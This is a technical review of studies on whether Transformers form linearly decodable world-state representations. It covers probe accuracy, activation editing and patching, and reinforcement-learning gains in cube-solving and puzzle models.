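Linear probes are justified for one way of coding the state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of Transformers in games with chance, represents the belief state as a list of probabilities, one for each possible hidden state. The probability of an observation $o$ is then $\sum_s P(o \mid s)\, b(s)$, a weighted sum of the list's entries. A linear probe can recover such predictions if the model stores the list or a linear transformation of it. For the small cube, however, the list would have 3,674,160 entries, far more than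 the 512 numbers in an activation. The model would have to use a more compact code, and colours might not be linear in it.

#### Compactness and consistency

Teoh and colleagues trained models on random routes through the streets of Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection. They compared Next-Latent Prediction with ordinary next-token training and with multi-token prediction, which trains the model to output several future tokens.

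| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | Next-Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation from the same intersection | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank of activations | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

Effective rank measures how many directions the activations use. If they vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, their effective rank is 10. Next-Latent Prediction reduced effective rank by two thirds. Multi-token prediction reduced it almost as much but did not make the model treat different routes to the same intersection more alike, so a lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean a more consistent representation.

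An experiment on shuffling five objects gives better evidence that the activations are usable. Two-layer Transformers trained on sequences of 12 shuffles failed on longer ones, with or without Next-Latent Prediction. But the small network had learned an update rule that was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36, starting from the Transformer's activation after the first token and then running without the Transformer.

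None of these tests measures whether a linear probe can read the state. The study's only linear probes predicted which words would appear up to 20 tokens later in children's stories. They did best on models trained with Next-Latent Prediction, especially for words further ahead. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the structure of the representations.

#### Why one-step prediction may not be a world model

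*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, September 2026) objects to methods that predict a single best guess for the next latent vector. It argues that a world model should give a distribution over next states that a planner can sample from repeatedly. Minimizing squared error yields only the average next state.

In one of their examples, the next value is the square of the current one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next value is 0, so a rule that predicts the average next value gives 0 when applied twice. The true average after two steps is 1, because the second step squares the noise from the first, and the squared noise averages 1. In another example, each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise. The fitted rule was almost exact, but its squared error still grew from 0.998 after one step to 5.10 after sixteen.

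Their main target is a method for time series in which the predictor doesn't receive the next observation, but the small network in Next-Latent Prediction receives the next token. The Transformer's next activation is a fixed function of the past and that token, so if $h_t$ contains enough of the past, there is no randomness left to average over. The randomness comes from sampling the tokens. On a cube, the moves themselves are also deterministic.

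In a more directly relevant example from the same study, a predictor given only one coordinate of a rotating point had a squared error of 2.27 after eight steps, compared with 0.03 for a predictor given the last eight observations. If $h_t$ lacks something that the next activation depends on, the small network will likewise have to average over the possible next activations. Small errors can also accumulate over several steps, which a low one-step loss won't reveal.

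### When prediction alone gives linear coordinates

Some objectives fix the coordinates without labels, under strong assumptions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give successive observations similar vectors while keeping the vectors' overall distribution Gaussian.

Suppose the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value one step later. Any feature the encoder learns is a mixture of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that sum to 1. The feature's correlation with its own next value is

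$$w_1 \rho + w_2 \rho^2 + w_3 \rho^3 + \cdots \leq \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.81. Making successive vectors as similar as possible therefore favours linear features. At the optimum, the learned vector is a rotation or reflection of the true variables, so a linear probe can recover them all. Klindt and colleagues also prove that this guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables within the class of worlds they consider.

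The experiments used images of a robot arm with two joints. With Gaussian joint angles, linear probes had an R-squared of up to 0.95. On recordings of an arm under a trained controller, the R-squared values for the two joints were 0.80 and 0.78 with the best spacing between frames, and 0.71 and about zero with adjacent frames.

A cube doesn't meet these assumptions, because its colours are discrete, its pieces can't occupy the same position and its moves have no noise. Even where the theorem holds, it identifies the true variables only up to a rotation, so each learned variable may be a mixture of several true ones, as *DSReg* (2026) points out. A linear probe can still separate them, although they can't be read from single coordinates. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) shows that, under further assumptions, using actions in the prediction can recover the variables individually. Each recovered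 variable may still be a nonlinear function of the true one, in which case a linear probe would recover the true variable only approximately.

### Predicting observations

A model can also learn to predict what an agent will see next. IRIS, a world model for Atari games, compresses each frame into 16 tokens, and a ten-layer Transformer then predicts the tokens of later frames. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes for the ball's position, the paddle's position and the score.

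In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position had an R-squared of 0.83 on the frame compressor's output and 0.85 on the best Transformer layer. Most of the linear decodability therefore came from compressing the image rather than from predicting the next one. The paddle and the score were almost perfectly decodable, but linear probes could also decode them from the raw pixels.

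The baselines for the ball are less helpful. Probes on pixels and on an untrained model had an R-squared below −1, much worse than always guessing the average position. Scores that low suggest the probes overfitted, so they don't show that the information was missing. The probes also covered only quantities visible in a single frame. The ball's velocity would better test what prediction adds, because working it out takes at least two frames.

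Zhang also probed DIAMOND, a world model that generates images with a different kind of network. In one of its later layers, nonlinear probes for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.91, while linear probes scored −0.27. Training DIAMOND to predict observations had left the position in that layer in a form that linear probes couldn't read. Ordinary prediction training didn't improve Zahorodnii's probe results on Flappy Bird either.

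Zhang tested whether IRIS uses the information the probes read by adding multiples of a probe's direction to activations in the middle of the Transformer. Larger additions changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses this information, because large changes in almost any direction would disturb the output, and Zhang didn't compare the results with those from random directions. The measure also didn't show whether the predicted ball moved as intended.

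### Memory without state labels

A model may only need somewhere to keep the state. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) trained Transformers to output the final position given a maze and a list of moves, without giving them the positions in between. One model had extra memory cells with no set purpose, and another had a memory laid out like the maze, which it updated after every move.

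| Model | 3×3 maze, 4 moves | 4×4 maze, 2 moves | 3×4 maze with rivers, 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 97.9% | 95.1% | 88.1% |
| Extra unstructured memory | 97.5% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| Spatial memory, text also available | 97.8% | 97.6% | 90.5% |
| Answer from spatial memory only | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

The unstructured memory did not help, even though the model using it fitted the 3×3 training data perfectly. The spatial layout helped on the two larger mazes. The biggest gains on the 3×3 and river mazes came when the model had to produce its answer from the spatial memory, without access to the map or the moves. The small network in Next-Latent Prediction has a similar restriction.

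These results show that structure and restricted access can improve state prediction, but not that they make the state linearly decodable. Potapov suggests probing the memory in future work, which would test this.

### Which forms fix the coordinates

| What the model predicts | What a low loss makes linearly decodable | Linear probes for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, through a linear state head | Every colour, at the layer the head reads | More accurate than after action-only training |
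| State as text in the sequence | The next token of the text, where the model predicts it | None on the chess models; no difference for planners |
| State as text, through a second decoder | Only that decoder's next token, inside the decoder | None |
| Its own next activation | Nothing beyond the next token | None |
| The next observation | The next observation token | Little gain over the frame compressor in IRIS |
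| The final position in a maze | The answer, where the model gives it | None |

Only the linear state head's loss requires the whole state to be linearly readable in fixed coordinates after every move. A loss on an algorithm's intermediate states would require the same if a linear layer output them. The other forms don't require this, but they may still make a state easier to read, as Othello-GPT's training did without any state loss.

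The probe gains on the cube may not extend to state prediction in general, because the model predicted the cube's state through a linear head. Replacing that head with one that has a hidden layer, and keeping everything else the same, would show how much the gains depend on it. If linear probes improved just as much, predicting the state would favour a linear code even without a linear head. If most of the gain disappeared while the model still predicted the colours correctly, the linear head would be the main cause.

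## Whether the model uses the state that the probe reads

A linear state head makes the cube's colours readable by a weighted sum, but its loss doesn't require the model to use them when choosing moves. To test whether the model uses the colours, researchers change an activation and observe the next move. Gupta and colleagues found that such edits succeeded more often on models trained to predict states than on action-only models. In *ORION*, a study of algorithmic tasks, the edits never succeeded. Neither kind of edit cleanly measures how much a model relies on the state, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

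### Information that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on a simple network that adds up word vectors still distinguished past from present with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 82.4% when the same network was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

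Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Colour information left over from state pretraining may be similar.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its representations and checking whether the model gets worse. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a property may be readable along several directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

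They applied the method to BERT, a language model whose activations each consist of 768 numbers. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word when that word was visible in its input. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
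| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. Phrase boundaries were also easy to read, but removing them did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

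Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how important the property was for the task, although six is a small number for a correlation. Importance also depended on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. For where phrases end, the drops were 1.5 and 0.4 points.

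### Editing the state of a cube

Gupta and colleagues replaced the state instead of only removing it. Suppose the model has received a scramble and the first few moves of a shortest solution, which leave the cube in state $S$. The researchers picked another state $T$ at random, as far from solved as $S$ but with no good next move in common. They then tried to make the model act as if the cube were in $T$:

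1. For each square $i$, they took two rows from the probe's matrix: $v_i$ for the square's colour in $S$, and $\tilde v_i$ for its colour in $T$.
2. They subtracted the activation's component along each $v_i$.
3. They added a multiple $\alpha_i$ of each $\tilde v_i$, large enough for the probe to score the colour in $T$ above every other colour by a margin $m$.
4. They rescaled the activation to its original length.
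5. They let the model finish its computation and checked whether its top move was a good one for $T$.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$h \leftarrow \Big(I - \sum_i \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\Big) h + \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde v_i .$$

The edits covered layers 5 to 7 of 8 on the small cube and layers 9 to 15 of 16 on the large cube, leaving out the last layer so that the model could still compute with the edited activation. The small-cube test had 36,440 instances, with at most 1,000 for each combination of starting distance and number of moves made. The best margin was 1 on the small cube and 4 on the large one.

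Edits succeeded more often on models trained with state prediction, for both cubes and for both pretraining and joint training. In these models, the edits also shifted more probability towards the good moves for $T$. Gupta and colleagues take this to suggest that these models rely more on their representation of the cube.

### What a higher success rate can mean

A success rate well above chance is evidence that the model's moves depend on the edited directions. $T$ always has at least one good next move, so a random move succeeds at least 11% of the time on the small cube and 6% on the large one.

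It is harder to conclude that action-only models rely on the state less, because they are also worse at solving cubes, and a model can pass this test only if it finds a good move for $T$. Suppose an edit makes two models behave exactly as if the cube were in $T$. If one normally finds a good move 80% of the time and the other 50%, their success rates on the test will also be 80% and 50%. Dividing each model's success rate by how often it finds a good move when the cube really is in $T$ would correct for this.

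#### Better probes make better edits

A second problem is that the researchers built the edits from the probes. Suppose a model chooses its move by how far the activation extends along a direction $u$, and the probe's direction $v$ is at an angle $\theta$ to $u$. An edit of size $s$ along $v$ shifts the activation by $s\cos\theta$ along $u$. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.9 for one model and 0.3 for another, the same edit has three times the effect on the first, although both models rely on $u$ equally.

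Step 3 doesn't correct for this, because it makes the edit larger until the probe gives the desired answer, whether or not the model's own computation would give that answer. After the edit, the probe reads $T$ in every model, including those where it was often wrong before.

The margin may also have favoured one kind of training. Gupta and colleagues chose the margin with the highest average success across the three training regimes, which may not have been the best one for action-only models. On the large cube, they chose the largest margin they tried, so an even larger one might have worked better.

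How the researcher fits the probe matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary linear regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the property, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Take one direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the activation hardly varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are about 0.50 and 0.10.

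Emneby and colleagues tested the resulting directions on a small Transformer that predicts symbols from a hidden three-state process, and on Llama-2-7B's knowledge of people's birth years. They also searched, without using a probe, for the direction that worked best for edits. Lower values in the table are better.

| Direction | Small model: reading error | Small model: error after edit | Llama-2: reading error | Llama-2: error after edit |
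|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty was the most accurate on both models but the least useful for editing. On Llama-2, editing along that probe's direction was no better than not editing. The researchers chose the penalty by how well the edits worked, so the table shows how well editing can work with a well-tuned penalty.

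The cube probes' weight decay and short training probably avoided the worst of this problem. But the probes used the same settings for every model. If training with a state head makes activations vary more along the colour directions, probes with those settings would find good editing directions more easily in state-trained models.

An edit can still work when the probe direction is somewhat wrong, though. *MetaOthello* used probes from one variant of Othello to edit the board in another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probes, even though the two sets of probe directions were only moderately similar. Both sets came from models that represented their boards well, so this doesn't show how well edits would work with the much weaker probes of an action-only cube model.

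### Swapping in real activations

Activation patching takes the model's activation at one layer in a run on a cube in state $T$ and uses it to replace the activation at that layer in the run with $S$. The later layers then finish the computation. The model itself produced the new activation, so the quality of the edit doesn't depend on a probe.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used this method on 100 pairs of almost identical game boards and checked which board's best move the model gave after the swap. As a control, it also swapped in activations from an unrelated board, and the model gave that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases.

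Swapping has its own difficulty, because it carries over everything in the activation. By the last layer of a cube model, the activation already determines the next move, so a swap there would transfer the move whether or not the model had used the colours to choose it. Swaps in earlier layers would be more informative. One could also replace only the part of the activation that the colour probes read:

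$$h_S \leftarrow h_S + P\,(h_T - h_S),$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the probe's rows. This depends on the probe again, but it gives that part of the activation values that occur in a real run.

Gupta and colleagues did not report testing whether whole swaps at the same layer work equally well in action-only and state-trained models, after allowing for how well each plays. If they do, the difference in Gupta and colleagues' results probably comes from the probes. If swaps work better in state-trained models, Gupta and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

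Even a successful swap may affect only the next output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped activations within a language model's written reasoning, just before the model mentioned one of several candidate answers. The model then mentioned the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The cube test also covers only the next move, so it doesn't show whether the edited state guides the rest of the solution.

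### ORION

*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) tested state supervision on tasks whose intermediate states are known exactly. In Folding, a program folds a square sheet several times and punches holes in it, and the model must list the cells of the original sheet that have holes. In GridShift, a program shifts the rows and columns of a grid, and the model must say where certain labels end up. The models had six layers and activations of 384 numbers.

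The state heads predicted facts such as how many layers of paper lie at each place on the sheet. Unlike the cube's state head, they had a hidden layer:

$$\hat z = W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. A low loss therefore doesn't require the state to be linearly decodable from $h$.

#### State supervision and positional encoding

Gokul and Meher trained four kinds of model, with or without state supervision and with either absolute or rotary encoding of token order. Absolute encoding gives each position in the sequence its own vector. Rotary encoding makes comparisons between tokens depend on the distance between them.

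All four trained on programs with one to four operations and on sheets or grids of size 4 or 6. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers on programs with five to eight operations, on sheets or grids of size 8, or on both together.

| Test | Absolute | Absolute, with states | Rotary | Rotary, with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, longer programs | 2.1 | 2.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
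| Folding, larger sheet | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Folding, both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| GridShift, longer programs | 9.3 | 6.3 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| GridShift, larger grid | 31.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| GridShift, both | 4.5 | 3.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 |

Almost all the improvement on longer programs came from rotary encoding. The model with rotary encoding alone reached 65.1%, and the model that combined it with state supervision reached 66.7%, although the abstract attributes the 66.7% to state supervision.

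Adding state supervision to rotary encoding produced small gains of 1.6 points on Folding and 2.4 points on GridShift, both statistically significant when compared problem by problem. In a separate experiment with 26-million-parameter models, the gain on Folding was 8.2 points, with an improvement in all five seeds.

#### The controls

Five controls were meant to show that the gain requires correct states in the right form. One was a model trained for longer without state labels. The others used random labels, partly corrupted labels, labels from other examples, or "hashed" labels, which held the correct state with its coordinates shuffled. On the test that combined longer programs with a larger size, the full model scored 2.2% on Folding and 22.5% on GridShift, while no control scored above 0.5% on Folding or 5.2% on GridShift.

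This comparison is misleading because all five controls used absolute encoding, while the full model used rotary encoding. The state-supervised model with absolute encoding is the fair comparison, and it scored 0.4% and 3.8%, about the same as the controls. The main text presents the failure of the hashed labels as evidence that the form of the labels matters. According to the appendix, however, models trained on hashed labels perform as well as models trained on the real ones when both use the same encoding.

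The hashed labels were also unlikely to make much difference with this kind of head. If the target's coordinates are shuffled in a fixed way, reordering the rows of $W_2$ and $b_2$ to match gives the same loss, so the layers below receive the same training signal. The main change was that Gokul and Meher had to switch off an extra loss on how the state changes from step to step. Running all the controls with rotary encoding would show whether correct states matter. With absolute encoding, every model does so badly on longer programs that a real benefit would be hard to detect.

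#### What changed inside the model

Before training, Gokul and Meher registered a prediction that state supervision would concentrate the state in a separate, lower-dimensional part of the activation. Their measurements went against this. They compared supervised and unsupervised models using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when one set of activations is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. The similarity stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 at every layer.

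By two measures, the activations of the supervised Folding model also spread over more dimensions. It took 26 dimensions to account for 90% of their variance, compared with 19 for the unsupervised model. The participation ratio, another estimate of how many dimensions the activations use, rose from 10.4 to 14.3. However, another measure, based on distances between neighbouring activations, fell from 12.2 to 10.1.

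A high similarity score from centred kernel alignment doesn't rule out a change in what a linear probe can read. The score mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, so it could stay high even if a new low-variance direction makes part of the state linearly decodable.

Gokul and Meher argue that supervision instead makes the activation move more steadily from one operation to the next. The average step, in units of the activations' usual spread, was 0.44 for the supervised model with rotary encoding and 1.18 for the unsupervised model with absolute encoding. But steadier steps didn't correspond to better answers. The supervised model with absolute encoding had an average step of 0.45 and solved 2.6% of the longer Folding programs, while the unsupervised model with rotary encoding had an average step of 1.36 and solved 65.1%.

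#### Removing and editing the state

Gokul and Meher tested whether the supervised model used the state by removing the eight-dimensional space that their state probe had found in the last layer. Before the removal, the model solved 88.2% of the problems.

| Eight directions removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Found by the state probe | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.005 |
| With the most variance (top principal components) | 0.150 |

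Gokul and Meher also edited activations towards the state that a different program would have produced. None of 200 edits made either the supervised or the unsupervised model give that program's answer. Gokul and Meher acknowledge that the model may not use the state in this way, or that the editing method may have been inadequate.

### Why the edits worked only on the cube

The removal test was done at the last layer, after which only the output layer reads the activation. A model could have used the state to compute its answer in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. Gupta and colleagues edited several consecutive layers and left the last layer unedited to process the result. Li and colleagues point out that a Transformer may build and use a world model across several layers, so controlling it may require editing more than one.

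Eight directions are also very few for these states. A 6×6 sheet with four triangles per cell has 144 places, each with its own number of layers, and a linear readout of eight directions gives at most eight independent numbers. The cube edits removed up to 24 directions on the small cube and 54 on the large one. In BERT, removing even the two-way distinction between the end of a phrase and everything else took 22 directions.

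If the state was also readable from other directions, the model could still use it after the removal. Fitting new probes to the remaining activations, as Elazar and colleagues' method does at every step, would test this. The top principal components hold much of the activations' total variance, so the damage from removing them doesn't show that they contain the state in particular. It would help to compare the effect of removing the probe's directions with the effect of removing random directions of equal variance.

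ORION's nonlinear heads may also matter. The cube's linear head requires each colour to correspond to a direction, and a linear edit moves the activation along such a direction. ORION's heads can read the state even if it is represented nonlinearly, in which case adding a vector may produce an activation that matches no state.

The criteria for success were also very different. A cube edit succeeds if one move, out of 9 or 18 possible moves, is good for the target state, which can happen by chance. An ORION edit succeeds only if the model gives the exact set of cells for the other program, so a partly effective edit counts as a failure.

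#### Two studies of puzzles

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) supports the view that a model may not rely on the directions a probe finds, even when it depends on the activation that contains them. The paper studies Sudoku and mazes, using a model that refines its answer over up to 16 passes. By the final pass, linear probes read properties such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones.

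Changing whole states had much larger effects. In Sudoku, setting the slower state to zero at every step cut the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's solution. In mazes, replacing the faster state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onwards. Replacing the slower state had little effect until the end, although probes could read information about the whole path from both states.

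If Rodrigues and Kang had tried only the probe directions, they would have found a null result like ORION's. Swapping whole activations between two Folding programs would show whether ORION's models are similar to theirs.

Edits with probe directions can have large effects on other puzzle models. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used probe vectors to edit a Sudoku Transformer's internal representation of the board, and the model's top prediction changed in at least 95% of runs at every layer. Changing the top prediction is a looser criterion than giving the right answer for a chosen target, and between 60% and 76% of the new predictions were still valid on the original board.

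### When decoding and causal effect come apart

Information can also affect a model's output before a linear probe can read it well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image Transformer to count black shapes. The model has an activation for each image patch and one for the CLS token, from which it computes its output. They swapped activations between images with different numbers of shapes and trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations.

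| Activation | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | Low to moderate | Changes the answer |
| Patch with a shape, last layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS token, last layers | High | Changes the answer |

In the middle layers, replacing the activation of a patch containing a shape with the activation of the same patch from an image with a different total moved the answer towards that total. The patch looked identical in both images, so its activation must have contained information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token gets this information from the patches in the middle layers and no longer depends on them by the end of the network. They found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

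The cube models' average probe scores come from their last four layers, which might likewise encode colours that a probe can read easily but the model no longer needs.

Models with similar probe accuracy can also differ widely in how often edits succeed. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether language models represent facts such as a golfer being an athlete. For facts about people, their method identified the right category 88% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 85% of the time in Qwen3 14B. Edits along the directions this method used changed the model's prediction as intended 64% of the time in Llama and 25% of the time in Qwen. Averaged over all five kinds of fact, edits to Llama succeeded 56% of the time, while random edits of the same size almost never did.

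A single probe direction can mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activation reversed the model's true-or-false answer in 18% of cases. They then split the activation into thousands of learned features. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe reversed 6% of answers, while removing 16 that were well aligned and also strongly affected the model's output reversed 12%.

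Information that a model doesn't currently use may still help it learn. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave language models the coordinates of lines and circles in technical drawings and asked how two of these shapes were related, for example whether two lines were parallel. Linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73 in macro-F1, which averages the score over the eight possible answers, while the models' own answers scored only 0.03 to 0.34. After fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, three of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.70. With the same 400 pairs, linear probes on the activations from before fine-tuning scored 0.61 to 0.63, while classifiers that worked directly from the coordinates scored at most 0.48.

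The activations therefore made the relations easier to learn from a few examples, even though the models had hardly used those relations in their answers. Liang and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have changed the representation as well as taught the models to use it. State prediction could similarly help a cube model by making the colours easy to use in later training, even if the model doesn't yet use them to choose its moves.

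## Whether higher probe accuracy predicts better performance

Gupta and colleagues trained their cube models further with reinforcement learning, and the models trained to predict states improved more than the action-only models. But studies of models that plan towards a goal image show that performance can change greatly while probe scores stay almost the same.

### Reinforcement learning on the cube

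Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. For each scrambled cube, the model produced eight sequences of moves. An attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it solved the cube and 0 if it didn't. In the variant that Gupta and colleagues used, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

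Training makes moves more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from attempts with a negative one. If two of the eight attempts solve the cube, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures have −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that cube.

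The reward depends only on whether the cube ends up solved, not on how accurately the model represents the colours. Any benefit from state prediction must therefore come from what the model learned earlier.

The table shows the percentage of test cubes that the large-cube models solved with at most three more moves than the shortest solution. Each figure is a mean over five seeds. The last two columns compare two uses of the second half of the data, $D_2$.

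| Training on $D_1$ | $D_1$ only | Same training on $D_2$ too | GRPO on $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| State pretraining, then actions | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Joint training | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO raised the solve rate by 2.2 points for action-only models, 4.4 for pretrained models and 3.9 for jointly trained ones. Relative to the models' starting solve rates, the gains were more similar, at about 15% for both action-only and jointly trained models and 19% for pretrained ones.

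Most of the benefit of state prediction was present before GRPO. Jointly trained models led action-only models by 11.0 points before GRPO and by 12.6 points after it.

On the small cube, joint training helped less when only shortest possible solutions counted. After GRPO, pretrained models found such a solution for 18.8% of test cubes, jointly trained models for 10.4%, and action-only models for 8.0%. The 2.4-point difference between jointly trained and action-only models is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds for action-only models, which was 2.8 points.

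### Probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO

The runs that varied only the amount of state pretraining test more directly whether probe accuracy predicts the gain from GRPO. All 41 models for each cube had the same fine-tuning and one epoch of GRPO. Gupta and colleagues compared each model's probe accuracy with how many points GRPO added to its solve rate.

| Correlation between probe accuracy and gain | Small cube | Large cube |
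|---|---|---|
| All 41 models | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| The 34 models above the lowest bin | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The six bins group the models by probe accuracy, with about seven models in each. The average gain in each bin shows why leaving out the lowest bin matters so much.

| Bin, by probe accuracy | Gain on small cube (points) | Gain on large cube (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
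| 3 | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| 6 (highest) | 23.9 | 6.0 |

#### Leaving out the lowest bin

Gupta and colleagues give a different reason for each cube. On the small cube, the models in the lowest bin solved at most about 2% of cubes before GRPO, so they received almost no rewards to learn from. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This is 15% when $p$ is 2%, but 0.08% when $p$ is 0.01%, which was the solve rate of the model without pretraining both before and after GRPO.

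On the large cube, the models in the lowest bin already solved 12% to 24% of the cubes, so they earned rewards. They gained more on average than the models in the next three bins, and within that lowest bin, models with higher probe accuracy tended to gain less. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to weaker solvers having more cubes left to learn to solve.

The first reason is convincing because it follows from how GRPO works. The second is a weaker reason to exclude models, since headroom affects every model to some degree and these seven are the ones that break the trend. The gains on the large cube also differ little, with bin averages between 4.7 and 6.0 points. The model with no state pretraining gained the most, rising 6.4 points from 12.1% to 18.5%. The model with the most pretraining gained 6.1 points, rising from 38.3% to 44.4%. Across all 41 large-cube models, probe accuracy accounts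 for only about 12% of the variation in gains (a correlation of 0.35).

#### What else pretraining changes

Even the strong correlation on the small cube doesn't show that readable colours caused the gains, because the amount of pretraining affects both. Probes are more accurate on models with more pretraining, but those models have also learned more about what each turn does and solve more cubes before GRPO begins.

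On the small cube, the solve rate before GRPO predicts the gain better than probe accuracy does. Its correlation with the gain is 0.99 across all 41 models, compared with 0.80 for probe accuracy, as calculated from the solve rates that Gupta and colleagues published for each model. Part of the difference arises because the relationship between probe accuracy and gain is curved, which lowers an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation for probe accuracy, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.96. Even so, a researcher could predict how much GRPO will help a small-cube model from its solve rate, without using a probe.

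On the large cube, probe accuracy predicts a model's solve rate, with a correlation of 0.96 before GRPO and 0.98 afterwards. It is much less useful for predicting how much GRPO will improve a model, because all the models improved by similar amounts.

To separate the effect of readable colours from the other effects of pretraining, researchers would need to compare models that solve the same number of cubes before GRPO but differ in probe accuracy. If the models with higher probe accuracy still gained more from GRPO, readable colours would be a more likely cause.

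### Dividing a fixed amount of data

In those 41 runs, pretraining never reduced the data for fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments in which the two stages split $D_1$, so each additional eighth of $D_1$ used for state pretraining left an eighth less for fine-tuning on moves. Both stages ran for the same number of epochs, from one to five, and were followed by one epoch of GRPO.

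With five epochs of training, models did best on both cubes when one eighth of the data went to state pretraining. A larger share lowered the solve rate. With shorter training, the best share was larger. Tests on the large cube covered only positions up to 11 moves from solved. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the best split may depend on model size and training setup.

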